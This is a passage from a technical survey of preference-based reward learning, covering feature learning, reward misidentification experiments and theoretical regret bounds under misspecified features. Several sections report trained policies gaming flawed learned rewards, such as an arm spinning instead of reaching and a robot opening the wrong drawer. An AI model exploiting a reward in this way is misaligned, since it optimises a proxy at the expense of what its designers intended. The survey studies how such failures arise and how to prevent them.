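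Every earlier state in a trace should have more of the feature than every later one, so a trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 741 ordered pairs. A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, but the score is the amount of the feature rather than the reward. The program then adds the new feature with a weight of zero and uses the original correction to set its weight.

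In three tasks on a real arm, each with one feature missing, an expert supplied up to ten traces. At every amount of data, the learned rewards were closer to the true reward than those of a neural network trained on demonstrations, which did not improve steadily with more demonstrations. Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator. Their features were worse than the expert's, but not significantly, and still produced better rewards than the expert's demonstrations did. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, extended the method to rewards taught from scratch. The method still did better most of the time, but its advantage was less clear when novices taught the features.

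The main weakness is that the researchers told participants which feature to teach. Someone who pushes the arm away on instinct may not know what bothered them, and even if they do, it isn't obvious what trace would teach a feature like comfort. The feature network also picked up spurious correlations when trained on positions and orientations together, so the researchers gave it only one or the other. Choosing between them requires knowing roughly what the feature depends on.

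### Asking which feature decided the choice

Questions about features fit more easily into a comparison. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two simulated drives and asked which they preferred and which feature was most responsible. The probability of naming feature f is proportional to

exp(β_f θ_f |ΔΦ_f|),

where β_f measures how reliably people name features and ΔΦ_f is the difference between the drives on that feature. An answer thus raises the estimated weight of the named feature relative to the others.

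Ten people answered 20 questions with the feature part and 20 without it. The researchers then learned a reward from each set and showed each person the resulting drives in ten new situations. People chose the drive learned from the richer questions 74% of the time. In a pilot study, people also compared drives more consistently when they were asked the feature question as well, and the estimated β rose from 1.6 to 5.65. For two drives whose scores differ by 0.5, this raises the chance of picking the better one from 69% to 94%. The algorithm favoured pairs of drives that differed in only a few features, which has an effect similar to that of matched pairs, and Basu and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the gain in consistency.

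People had to answer the feature queries from the program's own list of seven features. If their real reason was not on the list, they had to name a wrong one or skip the question, and the program discarded skipped questions. Such queries help the program weight known features faster, but they would reveal a missing feature only if people could answer "none of these" and say what they meant.

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) came closer to that by letting people describe their reasons in words. For each pair of mushrooms, a person says which one they prefer overall, which they prefer on each feature, and what mattered. The method treats any feature they don't mention as irrelevant to that choice. It then swaps the irrelevant values between the two mushrooms and keeps the label. If there are six features and the person mentions one, a single answer can yield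 31 extra comparisons.

This breaks up the correlations that cause confounding. If someone picks a green, heavy mushroom over a brown, light one because of its colour, the method adds a pair in which the green mushroom is the light one. But if weight also mattered and the person forgot to mention it, the artificial pairs push the estimated importance of weight towards zero, and more incomplete answers of this kind strengthen the error.

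In simulations, the method needed fewer comparisons than labels alone to learn an accurate reward, most clearly when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task where GPT-4 turned people's written descriptions into lists of relevant features. Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of question, and got similar results. Those who gave descriptions did not take significantly longer or report more frustration than those who gave only overall preferences, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected with groups of 12. More importantly, participants followed reward functions the researchers had written out for them, so the study did not test whether people can name the reasons behind their own preferences.

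People may not always have to specify a missing feature by hand. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues added one neural feature to four hand-written ones and trained it on comparisons alone. Fifteen drivers each answered 100 questions, and the extra feature improved predictions on new pairs by 2% to 21% for all but one of them. But the network could build a feature only from its inputs, which included the distance between two cars but not which one was in front, so it could not represent a preference for being ahead. After the researchers added an input that distinguished being ahead from being behind, one driver's learned feature showed that preference.

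### Recent work on finding the gap

Since 2024, researchers have increasingly used language models to propose the features. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) describes a method in which a language model receives a demonstration and the movement that scores highest under the current reward, names a feature that could explain the difference, and writes code to compute it. The program then refits the weights, checks them against the demonstrations, and repeats these steps if a feature is still missing. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the user's verbal corrections determine which features to include, and demonstrations determine their weights.

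In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features that the teacher handled carelessly. If the teacher controls a feature, it varies little across their demonstrations. If it varies as widely as in simulated movements that ignore it, the teacher either doesn't care about it or had too much else to attend to, and the demonstrations cannot show which. The robot therefore names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In simulation and with a real arm, this recovered the reward better than untargeted requests did.

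*Asking Smarter Questions*, by the same researchers, uses the diagnosis to choose comparisons. The program keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, discards those for the neglected ones, and assumes that features a language model considers irrelevant have weights near zero. It then asks the person to compare pairs that differ on the neglected features and tells them to focus on those features. In simulation, starting from the corrected estimates did up to 30.8% better than standard active selection with few questions.

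When people are told to focus on one feature, the program models their answers as depending on that feature alone. If they still react to other features, leaving those out of the model causes the same shrinkage and confounding as in the layout example. Showing people pairs matched on the other features would avoid this.

Both of these 2026 methods also start from a list of candidate features. They can detect that a person has neglected the distance to the laptop only because somebody, or a language model, put that distance on the list. A language model is good at suggesting concerns that most people share, but probably worse at suggesting unusual ones, which the person still has to describe or demonstrate to the robot.

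## Simulated control tasks with irrelevant and hidden features

A simulation lets researchers measure the harm from a wrong reward, because they write the true reward themselves. They can generate labels from it, fit a reward model to those labels, train a policy on that model and score the policy with the true reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) did this with neural networks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. With the largest datasets, their reward models predicted more than 90% of held-out comparisons correctly, yet some of the resulting policies almost never completed the task. They call this combination reward misidentification.

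### Accurate predictions and failed tasks

The experiments used three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

To get movements of varying quality, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and replaced a share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. They then compared every pair within sets of 40, 120 or 324 movements, giving 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. The movement with the higher true reward was always labeled as preferred, so the labels contained no noise, and the reward model's inputs included everything the true reward depends on. The table gives results for the three dataset sizes in order, averaged over three training runs.

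| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 94%, 96%, 97% | 4%, 5%, 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 89%, 96%, 98% | 6%, 44%, 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 87%, 92%, 93% | 0%, 0%, 1% | 97% |

A policy can also fail because its training went badly. To rule this out, Tien and colleagues computed the learned reward of both policies, and in all three tasks the failing policy scored higher than the successful one. In Reacher with the most data, the failing policy had a learned reward of 45.0 and a true reward of −42.7, while the successful policy had a learned reward of 3.4 and a true reward of −5.6.

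In a fourth task, HalfCheetah, a simulated animal has to run forwards. The policy still did poorly with 52,326 comparisons, but the same check showed that the problem was in the policy's training rather than the reward model, because the learned reward was much lower for this policy than for the successful one. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs.

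### From a weak correlation to a spinning arm

The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the force used. The reward model's inputs also included the joints' angles and turning speeds, which are irrelevant. In the training movements, faster turning was correlated with slightly higher reward, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The policy trained on this model folded the arm and spun it as fast as possible.

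A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such a small error can do this. Suppose the distance to the target lies between 0 and 1, the true reward is minus that distance, and the learned reward adds 0.02 times the speed. If speeds in the compared movements range from 0 to 5, the extra term changes a score by at most 0.1, so it reverses the order only of pairs with nearly equal distances. If distance and speed are spread evenly and independently over these ranges, the learned reward still orders 97% of pairs correctly. But an arm spinning at a speed of 100 gains 2 points, so it scores at least 1 wherever its tip is, while an arm resting on the target scores 0. Speed correlated with success in the training movements only because of how the expert moved, and a policy can increase speed without reaching for the target.

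Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance in Reacher, almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help in Feeding, where the main mistake involved a relevant input. Most of the training movements approached the mouth from the front, where moving the spoon further back always brings it closer. The reward model rewarded moving the spoon back rather than its closeness to the mouth, so the policy carried the spoon up to the head and even behind it.

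### Why held-out comparisons give no warning

Held-out comparisons come from the same mix of movements as the training data, so they contain hardly any fast spinning. Tien and colleagues compared the learned and true rewards using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. EPIC is a rescaled correlation, so we can convert the distances to correlations. In one experiment, a larger network did slightly better than a smaller one on the training movements, where their rewards had correlations of 0.91 and 0.89 with the true reward. On the movements seen during policy training, the larger network's correlation was 0.00 and the smaller network's was 0.28.

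Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found a similar gap in a simulated robot that plans by search. At each step, the planner generates 256 candidate movements close to those of a policy that imitates demonstrations, then executes an average of the candidates, weighted towards those with the highest scores. On a drawer-opening task, a reward model fitted to 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 88%, but its correlation with the true reward across the planner's candidates was 0.07. Concentrating the weight on the top-scoring candidates cut the average true reward from 707 to 504, while the imitating policy alone earned 898.

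Labels from a person gave an even higher held-out accuracy of 97%, but the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs with the same hard search. This was probably because the person had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true reward, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs. When they kept only the pairs the person had decided, also ordered by true reward, it never opened. The planner's candidates at each step differ only slightly, so it depends on the close pairs, which people find hardest to judge and which contribute least to measured accuracy.

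A rising success rate can also mislead, because one kind of failure may become more common at the same time. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a policy to open the middle of several drawers, using a reward model that scores camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Before training, a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time, which looks adequate, but it outscored a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The overall figure was higher because most failures were of other kinds and scored low. Optimisation makes an outcome more frequent if it scores above the outcomes it can replace, so wrong-drawer failures could become more common without outscoring successes. On a physical robot, the same training raised wrong-drawer failures from 8% to 24% of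 trials.

### Hiding the food

To test missing features, Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that described the food in Feeding, such as how much was in the mouth and how much on the floor. The policy's success rate was 97% with all inputs and 4% without the food inputs. Without them, it brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. The reward model had put too much weight on the spoon's distance from the mouth and on some irrelevant joint and action inputs.

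A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view still succeeded 99% of the time. It did not need information about the food as an input because the true reward already took the food into account. An input can therefore be essential for learning the reward even when a policy can perform well without it.

Hiding the food also reduced the learned reward's correlation with the true reward on the training movements, from 0.95 to 0.06, while adding irrelevant inputs caused no such drop. The error was therefore present before any policy moved outside the training data. A developer who knew the true reward could have found it there, but real developers don't, so they have to rely on indirect signs such as repeated labels.

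### When more comparisons did not help

Only the hidden food is a clear case of persistent bias in the strict sense. If two movements give the reward model identical inputs and differ only in whether the food falls off, they get the same score however many comparisons the model is trained on. Tien and colleagues did not vary the dataset size in this experiment, so this conclusion rests on the argument, not on a measured plateau. Some of the missing information may also be recoverable, since the spoon's angle probably predicts spilling.

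In the other experiments the inputs were sufficient, and the failures have several causes. Feeding improved greatly with more data, from 6% success to 60%. The Reacher results are less clear. True reward fell from −11.9 with 7,140 comparisons to −42.7 with 52,326, but the success rate rose from 5% to 10%, and three training runs are too few to establish the direction of the trend. The largest dataset also had 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only eight times as many movements, all from the same mix of expert and random actions. More comparisons of this kind provide little information about an arm spinning at full speed.

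Reward learning failed on Itch Scratching even with the most data, a larger network, no irrelevant inputs and perfect labels. A scratch requires contact far enough from the last contact point and without too much force, and the network did not learn to detect this from its inputs. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input for whether a scratch had occurred. A flexible network could presumably learn to combine the original inputs from enough varied data, but 52,326 comparisons were not enough.

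Most surprisingly, more comparisons made the policy worse when the labels were noisy, that is, when the simulated person chose according to the Bradley-Terry model instead of always picking the better movement. This happened even though the share of wrong labels stayed just under 3%. Models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% did worse than models trained on less data with 98.5%. The theory of limiting weights does not predict this, because the noisy labels followed exactly the model that the fit assumes. Tien and colleagues attribute it to worse generalisation outside the data. Their EPIC measurements support this explanation, but it remains tentative because the correlations differ by only about 0.02.

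A different problem arises when an irrelevant feature is perfectly correlated with the relevant one in training. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, simulated a robot that should pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. The learned reward ranked 98% of ordinary test pairs correctly, but only 54% once the colours were swapped. When a reward was trained on two tasks together, its accuracy on swapped pairs rose from 57% with 200 comparisons per task to 69% with 2,000.

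In these comparisons, "larger" and "redder" fit every label equally well, so even unlimited data of this kind would not single out one rule, and the network's architecture and training determine which one it learns. A modest number of pairs with a large blue cube would distinguish the two rules. Hwang and colleagues instead attached a reason to each label ("the cube is larger") and trained the model to use that reason to explain the choice. With 2,000 comparisons, this raised accuracy on swapped pairs to 91%, and most of the gain remained when only a quarter of the labels had reasons.

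Bias can also persist when the correlation is imperfect. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways this can happen. An irrelevant feature may be more common among the preferred options, or the model may shift some of a relevant feature's weight to it, as happened with layout and correctness. A post about this work, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, describes neural networks whose accuracy under reversed correlations stayed near 25% as the number of comparisons increased from 2,000 to 128,000.

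A later experiment by Moya and colleagues suggests one way this happens. A small language model learned to recommend hotels whose value depended on price, distance, star rating and a random component the model could not see. Seven irrelevant fields, such as the building's age, were correlated with the total value, so they carried information about the hidden component. A model that predicts choices as well as possible will use them however much data it has. Adding 500 well-chosen tied pairs, in which only the irrelevant fields differed, raised accuracy to 92% when the correlations were reversed, compared with 75% for 500 tied pairs picked at random.

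### When low error guarantees low regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) works out which data distributions rule out reward misidentification. Let D be the distribution of situations and actions in the data. Let ε be the largest average error under D that developers accept in the reward model, as a fraction of the true reward's range. Let L be the regret they want to stay below, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. D is safe if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

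If every action in every situation has some probability under D, then D is safe for a small enough ε. It suffices that

ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) × (range J / range R) × D_min × L.

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, and D_min is the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action. Range J is the difference in total reward between the best and worst policies, and range R is the range of the reward for a single step. The product of (1 − γ) and range J / range R is never more than 1. If the rarest combination makes up a millionth of the data and L is 0.1, the average error must therefore be below 0.00000007 of the reward's range. Fluri, Lang and colleagues show that the bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof would not improve it much.

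For a fixed error tolerance ε, they show that a data distribution D is unsafe whenever some bad policy uses only situations and actions with a total probability below ε. Suppose developers accept an average error of 1%, and the situations and actions a harmful policy uses make up 0.5% of the data. A reward model can give all of these the top score and be right everywhere else. Its average error is at most 0.5%, so it passes, yet the harmful policy is optimal under that model. If there are more than 100 harmful policies with no actions in common, at least one must have a probability below 1%, so no dataset is safe at that ε.

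The KL penalty used in chatbot training does not remove the problem. Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF can still produce high regret if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives some bad answer with low enough probability. Under the formula for the penalised policy, an answer with a reference probability of one in a million becomes as likely as all the others combined if the reward model scores it about 14β higher, where β is the weight on the penalty. The penalty therefore prevents this only while the reward model's errors on rare answers are smaller than that.

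These are worst-case results. They show that a harmful reward model could pass the test, not that training is likely to find it, and Fluri, Lang and colleagues leave open how often it does. The spinning arm shows that it sometimes happens with ordinary networks and ordinary data. The theory also separates the two kinds of failure. With the right features and full coverage, more comparisons can in principle push the error below any threshold, even if the number needed is absurd. With a missing feature, persistent bias may keep the error above the required ε, which puts the guarantee out of reach. (How large the bias is for slightly distorted features is a separate calculation.)

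### Which comparisons helped

When preference data lacks some kinds of comparisons, adding a few of them can help. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF (2025)*, adding 50 such comparisons made the learned rewards produce near-optimal behaviour more often.

The obvious way to find the missing kinds is to label what the policy does. When Bakshi and Bose collected 250 of their 500 drawer labels from the planner's own movements, the average true reward under hard search rose from 504 to 834. When they also used five reward models and penalised disagreement between them, it reached 975, about the same as with 2,000 ordinary labels and a single model. In a second task, sliding a plate, 2,000 ordinary labels did not make hard search safe.

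Tien and colleagues had less success. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten movements from the latest policy, added comparisons between these and the older data, and retrained, but the policy stayed poor. They also tried subtracting a penalty for leaving the training distribution, estimated by a second network, but the policy exploited errors in that network too.

Labelling only the policy's movements can produce a reward that works poorly for training new policies. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) trained a policy and a reward model together in HalfCheetah, keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Training the policy for longer between rounds of labelling improved that policy, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished reward did worse. Nearly all the compared movements were good by then, which probably left the reward model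 with little information about how to get from bad movements to good ones. A mixture like Bakshi and Bose's, half from the policy and half from broader data, avoids this.

Neither source is enough when an input is hidden. Comparisons of spilled spoonfuls could lead the model to penalise the speeds and spoon angles that go with spilling, but a later policy could break that correlation too.

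## Slightly wrong features: how large the remaining error is and when it is harmless

In the feeding task, hiding the food removed an input altogether. More often the input is present but slightly wrong, because a camera measures a distance inaccurately or a program can only estimate what a user wants. A small error in the features sometimes causes only a small persistent bias, but it can also do a lot of harm, and some large errors do none.

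### Features computed from a guess about a hidden state

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, by Zolnouri and Cayci, bounds the error when a learner cannot observe the state of the world directly. For example, a dialogue system observes a user's messages but not the user's goal. If it computes features from the latest message alone, it is missing a feature, because it cannot distinguish users who send the same message but have different goals. It can instead keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and update it after each observation using a learned model of how states change and what observations they produce. A trajectory's features are then the expected features under the belief, summed over its T steps. This replaces a missing feature with a distorted one, because the learned model is never exactly right.

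Each belief builds on the one before, so errors could pile up. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay bounded if

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states, and κ_Φ is the corresponding overlap for observation probabilities. The expected belief error is then at most 1/(1 − α) times the error that a single step can add, so at α = 0.5 it is at most twice that error. The condition fails whenever two different states lead with certainty to two different next states, because κ_P is then zero. Many mechanical systems behave this way, so the bound does not cover them, although their errors might stay small for other reasons.

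Now suppose that people's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the exact features, while the learner fits its weights to the distorted ones. Let ε_b be the belief error averaged over a trajectory, where an error of 0.05 means that the two beliefs differ by at most 5 percentage points on any set of states. With high probability, the error in the fitted weights is at most

C₁/√N + C₂ε_b/√ζ + C₃√ζ,

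where N is the number of comparisons and the constants depend on the size of the features and the length of the trajectories.

The sampling term, C₁/√N, is the usual error from having finitely many labels. The belief term, C₂ε_b/√ζ, arises because the true weights generally no longer solve the equation for the limiting weights when the features are distorted. The discrepancy is at most proportional to ε_b. More comparisons slightly raise the belief term, because the guarantee has to cover every trajectory in the data, so the guaranteed ε_b grows with the logarithm of N.

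The name of the regularisation term, C₃√ζ, is misleading, because the fit contains no penalty and only limits the length of the weight vector. The term comes from how Zolnouri and Cayci measure error in their proof. They count errors along the directions in which the compared trajectories differ, and add a small amount ζ in every direction so that none is left out. The proof needs ζ to be roughly proportional to the belief error ε_b, so the belief term and the regularisation term both shrink like √ε_b. Halving them requires cutting ε_b to a quarter.

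### What the simulation adds to the bound

To test the bound, Zolnouri and Cayci simulated a problem with 20 states, 5 actions, 5 reward features and trajectories of 10 steps. They skipped the belief updates and perturbed the exact beliefs by a set amount, from ε_b = 0.05 to 0.30. They drew labels from the exact features, fitted the weights to the perturbed ones, and repeated this 100 times for each setting, with 10 to 50,000 comparisons. The median error fell as the number of comparisons grew. For the same number of comparisons, it was generally larger when the beliefs were perturbed more, and it always stayed below the bound.

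The bound has the right shape, but its value is uninformative in this simulation. The fit limits the weight vector to a length of 1, so the error on this scale cannot exceed about 4 whatever the labels are. At ε_b = 0.05, the bound's belief term alone is 6.1, and its regularisation term adds 1.9. Allowing a 5% chance of failure, the sampling term adds about 84 with 10 comparisons and 1.2 with 50,000.

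The scale also changes between the curves, because ζ grows with ε_b. The same error in the weights can count up to 2.7 times as much at ε_b = 0.30 as at 0.05, so part of the gap between the curves may come from how the error is measured. When Zolnouri and Cayci used ordinary distance instead, some of the curves crossed, although worse beliefs still tended to give worse weights.

An upper bound limits how large the error can be, but the actual error could still go to zero. For example, if the learner confuses two states that have the same features, ε_b is positive but the features are exactly right, so there is no persistent bias. If every feature comes out 10% too small, the weights come out 11% too large and every predicted choice is correct.

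The equation for the limiting weights does show a floor on the error in particular cases. Suppose a single feature has a true weight of 1 and differs between the two options by +1 or −1 equally often. In a random 10% of pairs, the learner gets the sign of the difference wrong. When it reads a difference of +1, people pick the first option 0.9σ(1) + 0.1σ(−1) of the time, which is 68% instead of 73%. The limiting weight is therefore 0.78, an error of 0.22 that more comparisons can't remove. Random distortions like those in the simulation probably leave a floor too, but its height depends on which states the learner confuses as well as on ε_b.

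### How much a small mismatch can cost

For a system that picks actions, an error in the weights matters only through the actions it leads to. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, study this in a linear bandit. In each round of a bandit problem, a learner picks one of k actions and sees a numerical reward for it. Here each action has d features, and some linear function of those features is within ε of the true reward for every action. Even with enough data, the learner loses about ε√d per round in the worst case, which is √d times the error in the linear approximation.

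The factor √d comes from extrapolation. To predict the reward of an action it has not tried, the learner combines the rewards of those it has tried, each of which can be off by ε. With one feature, extrapolating from an action whose feature is 0.1 to one whose feature is 1 multiplies the error by ten. Measuring actions with large features in varied directions keeps this factor small. Lattimore and colleagues use a classic theorem on experimental design to show that a well-chosen set of about 4d log log d + 16 actions limits the factor to √(2d). If the learner measures those actions without noise and picks the action with the highest predicted reward, its choice is at most 2ε(1 + √(2d)) worse than the best.

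If rewards range from 0 to 1, ε = 0.01 and d = 100, then ε√d is 0.1. Over 1,000 rounds, the loss from the mismatch is therefore about 100 points, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, whereas a loss of ε per round would total 10. The guarantee for the noiseless version is a loss of at most 0.30. In tasks with many steps, the bound on the loss is also divided by (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, so γ = 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000.

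A more careful algorithm cannot avoid the factor in general. In d dimensions, a huge number of feature vectors can be nearly at right angles to one another. If each action has one of these vectors and a linear reward points along the vector of a single action, that action gets a reward of δ and all the others get rewards close to zero. Suppose the true reward of all the others is exactly zero. The linear model is still within ε of the truth, but the learner sees only zeros until it happens to try the one good action, and the features don't help it find that action.

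The loss per round in this construction is

ε√((d − 1)/(8 ln k)),

and it continues for about k/2 rounds. With a million actions and d = 3,072, the size of the internal representation in one small Llama model, it is about 5.3ε. With d = 100 it is slightly less than ε, so there is no proven amplification at all. The worst case therefore needs many features and an enormous number of actions. A chatbot choosing among possible answers has both, although nothing suggests that its features are arranged in this unhelpful way.

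Ordinary prediction does not have this problem. If the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, the average squared error is of order d/n + ε² after n observations, with no d multiplying ε². The learner in the bandit does worse because picking the highest prediction favours actions whose reward it has overestimated. (Choosing comparisons badly can amplify the error further.)

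Lattimore and colleagues assume numerical rewards, but their negative result also applies to comparisons. Anyone who knows the rewards of two actions can flip a suitably weighted coin to produce a Bradley-Terry label. A method that found the good action from labels could therefore find it from numerical rewards, using at most two measurements per label. The positive result is harder to extend to comparisons because it relies on least squares.

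### A lower bound for data collected in advance

A reward model usually learns from a fixed dataset instead of choosing its own measurements. For that setting, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove a lower bound that holds for every learner, including one that ignores the reward model and outputs a policy directly. Let s be the root-mean-square error of the best available reward model on the data, and let C be a coverage number, so that an action which may turn out to be the best can be as rare as 1 in C. For some true reward, the expected regret is then at least

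(1/48)(s√C + R√(C log₂M / N)),

where R is the range of the rewards, M is the number of candidate reward models and N is the number of observations. The part with s does not shrink as N grows.

As a numerical example of their construction, let rewards be 0 or 1, with s = 0.01, C = 10 and N = 10,000. Half of the data comes from 43 situations in which every candidate reward model rates two actions as equal. In fact, the rarer action is better or worse than the other by about 0.045, with the direction chosen at random in each situation. The dataset contains about 12 observations of the rarer action per situation, and the standard error of an average of 12 such rewards is about 0.14, so the learner can do little better than guess which action is better.

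With a million observations, though, a learner could tell which action is better in each of those 43 situations. The lower bound still holds at that sample size only because the construction then uses 4,300 situations, which leaves about 12 observations of the rare action in each. The result therefore means that for any amount of data, some problem with the given s and C needs more. On any one of these problems, a flexible enough learner would eventually remove the error with more data, but a reward model restricted to the candidates would not, because it keeps rating the two actions as equal.

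The loss is also a smaller amplification of the error than it seems. In this example s√C is 0.032, about three times the average error s, and the theorem guarantees only a 48th of that. The best reward model's largest error in any one situation is 0.045, and Lee and colleagues point out that their bound is of the same order. The average error is lower only because the model is right almost everywhere else. In Lattimore and colleagues' result, by contrast, the factor of √d multiplies the largest error.

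This bound is also for numerical rewards. The coin-flip argument does not show whether it holds for preferences, because the learner here sees single noisy rewards instead of the true averages. Lee and colleagues leave the Bradley-Terry model to future work.

### Mismatches that comparisons cancel

Some errors in the features cancel out when people compare two answers to the same prompt. For example, an easy prompt may raise the ratings of all its answers by the same amount. A model whose features leave out the prompt's difficulty will then misestimate each rating, but this error does not affect the difference between two of them.

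Lee and colleagues construct a case in which fitting ratings directly makes a model favor the worse type of answer. It has an easy prompt, a hard prompt, and two types of answer. Type A is better by 1/8 on both prompts, and the easy prompt adds 3/4 to any answer's rating. In the data, three quarters of the type A answers were written for the hard prompt, and three quarters of the type B answers for the easy one. The average rating is therefore 0.31 for type A and 0.56 for type B. A model whose only feature is the answer's type will score type B higher if it is fitted directly to these ratings, however many there are. The same model will correctly score type A higher by 1/8 if it is fitted to the differences between answers to the same prompt.

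In practice the advantage is smaller. Lee and colleagues fitted linear scores to a Llama model's internal representations of its answers to 800 prompts, using ratings from three existing reward models. With 512 rated answers per prompt, fitting differences reduced regret on new prompts by 10% to 24% compared with fitting the ratings directly. In a synthetic problem with no prompt effect, direct fitting did better because few pairs in the data differed in the feature that mattered. Fitting differences also cancels only effects that are equal for both answers, unlike the effect of correctness in the layout example.

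### A badly fitted reward that still picks the best action

The lower bounds describe the worst true reward for a given mismatch. In *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) instead ask which true rewards are safe even when the mismatch is large. Their main example has two actions and one feature, which is 3 for the first action and 1 for the second. The model predicts rewards of 3θ and θ, so it prefers the first action whenever θ is positive.

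Suppose the true rewards are 20 and 3, and the learner sees them without noise. No θ fits both. A least-squares fit to n₁ observations of the first action and n₂ of the second gives

θ = (60n₁ + 3n₂)/(9n₁ + n₂).

For any mix of observations, the fitted weight lies between 3, which fits the second action exactly, and 20/3, which fits the first. The weight is therefore positive, so the learner always picks the first action and has no regret.

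With true rewards of 20 and 18, the fit is much worse. Every θ misses at least one of the rewards by 8.5 or more, although the rewards differ by only 2. With equal numbers of observations, the model predicts 23.4 and 7.8. But θ still lies between 20/3 and 18, so the learner picks the right action every time.

Changing the rewards a little more shows where the safety ends:

| True rewards | Smallest possible largest error | Range of fitted weights | Action chosen |
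|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 3 | 2.75 | 3 to 6.7 | First, correctly |
| 20 and 18 | 8.5 | 6.7 to 18 | First, correctly |
| 20 and −3 | 7.25 | −3 to 6.7 | Depends on the mix |
| 18 and 20 | 10.5 | 6 to 20 | First, wrongly |

If the first action's reward is 20 and the second's is −3, the learner picks the wrong action when the data contains more than 20 observations of the second action for each one of the first. The mismatch is smaller here than in the harmless case of 20 and 18, so the size of the mismatch is a poor guide to the harm. For this pair of features, the first action is best and the learner picks it whatever the mix of data exactly when the first action's reward is higher than the second's and both are positive.

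Banerjee and Gopalan generalise the condition to d features. For each set of d actions whose features are linearly independent, exactly one weight vector reproduces the d rewards. If all of these weight vectors rank the truly best action first, then so does every least-squares fit, whatever the mix of actions in the data, because each fit is a weighted average of these vectors. When the condition holds with some margin, two standard bandit algorithms have a total regret of order √T over T rounds, so the average loss per round goes to zero. One algorithm usually picks the action with the highest predicted reward and sometimes a random one, and the other adds a bonus for uncertainty to its predictions. Neither algorithm requires any information about whether the model is wrong.

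They prove this for numerical rewards, but the condition extends to the limiting weights of a Bradley-Terry fit. Because σ is increasing, each error p* − σ(xᵀθ) equals a positive number times the gap between the true reward difference and the fitted one, xᵀθ. The limiting weights therefore satisfy the same equation as a least-squares fit to the true differences with a positive weight on each pair, and the theorem allows any positive weights. The check now covers sets of d pairs instead of sets of d actions.

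This explains why the mix of pairs mattered so much in the layout example. Agreeing pairs alone would give a layout weight of 3 and conflicting pairs alone −1, so the sign of the weight depends on the mix. In the example with maths answers, each kind of pair gives a positive weight on its own, so any mix ranks an answer with a worked example above one without. The two-action example is not misspecified when people only compare the actions, because θ = 1 reproduces the difference between 20 and 18 exactly.

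The condition is of limited use as a safety check because it requires the true rewards, which nobody has in practice, and because with 10 features and 1,000 actions there are about 10²³ sets to examine. It also depends on which actions are available. If the example gains a third action with a feature of 10 and a true reward of 0, the fitted θ is still positive for any mix that includes one of the original actions. The learner therefore prefers the worthless action and loses 20 each time, even after trying it thousands of times. The spinning arm was a similar failure, in which an extreme feature value outweighed everything else.

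### Small errors in the model of the person

Like the features, the model's assumption about how people turn rewards into choices can be slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much this matters when a program learns from demonstrations. It measures the error in the human model by the KL divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the assumed behaviour.

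Their negative result is that, for any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any tolerance, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half the largest possible value.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines which numbers have high reward. The learner assumes that the person picks better numbers more often. The person behaves exactly as assumed, except that when θ is almost 0, they are a billion times more likely to pick from a tiny interval next to 1. If they pick 1, the learner infers that θ is close to 1 when it is really close to 0. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the person picks from it less than once in 1,000 actions, and the divergence is only about 0.01.

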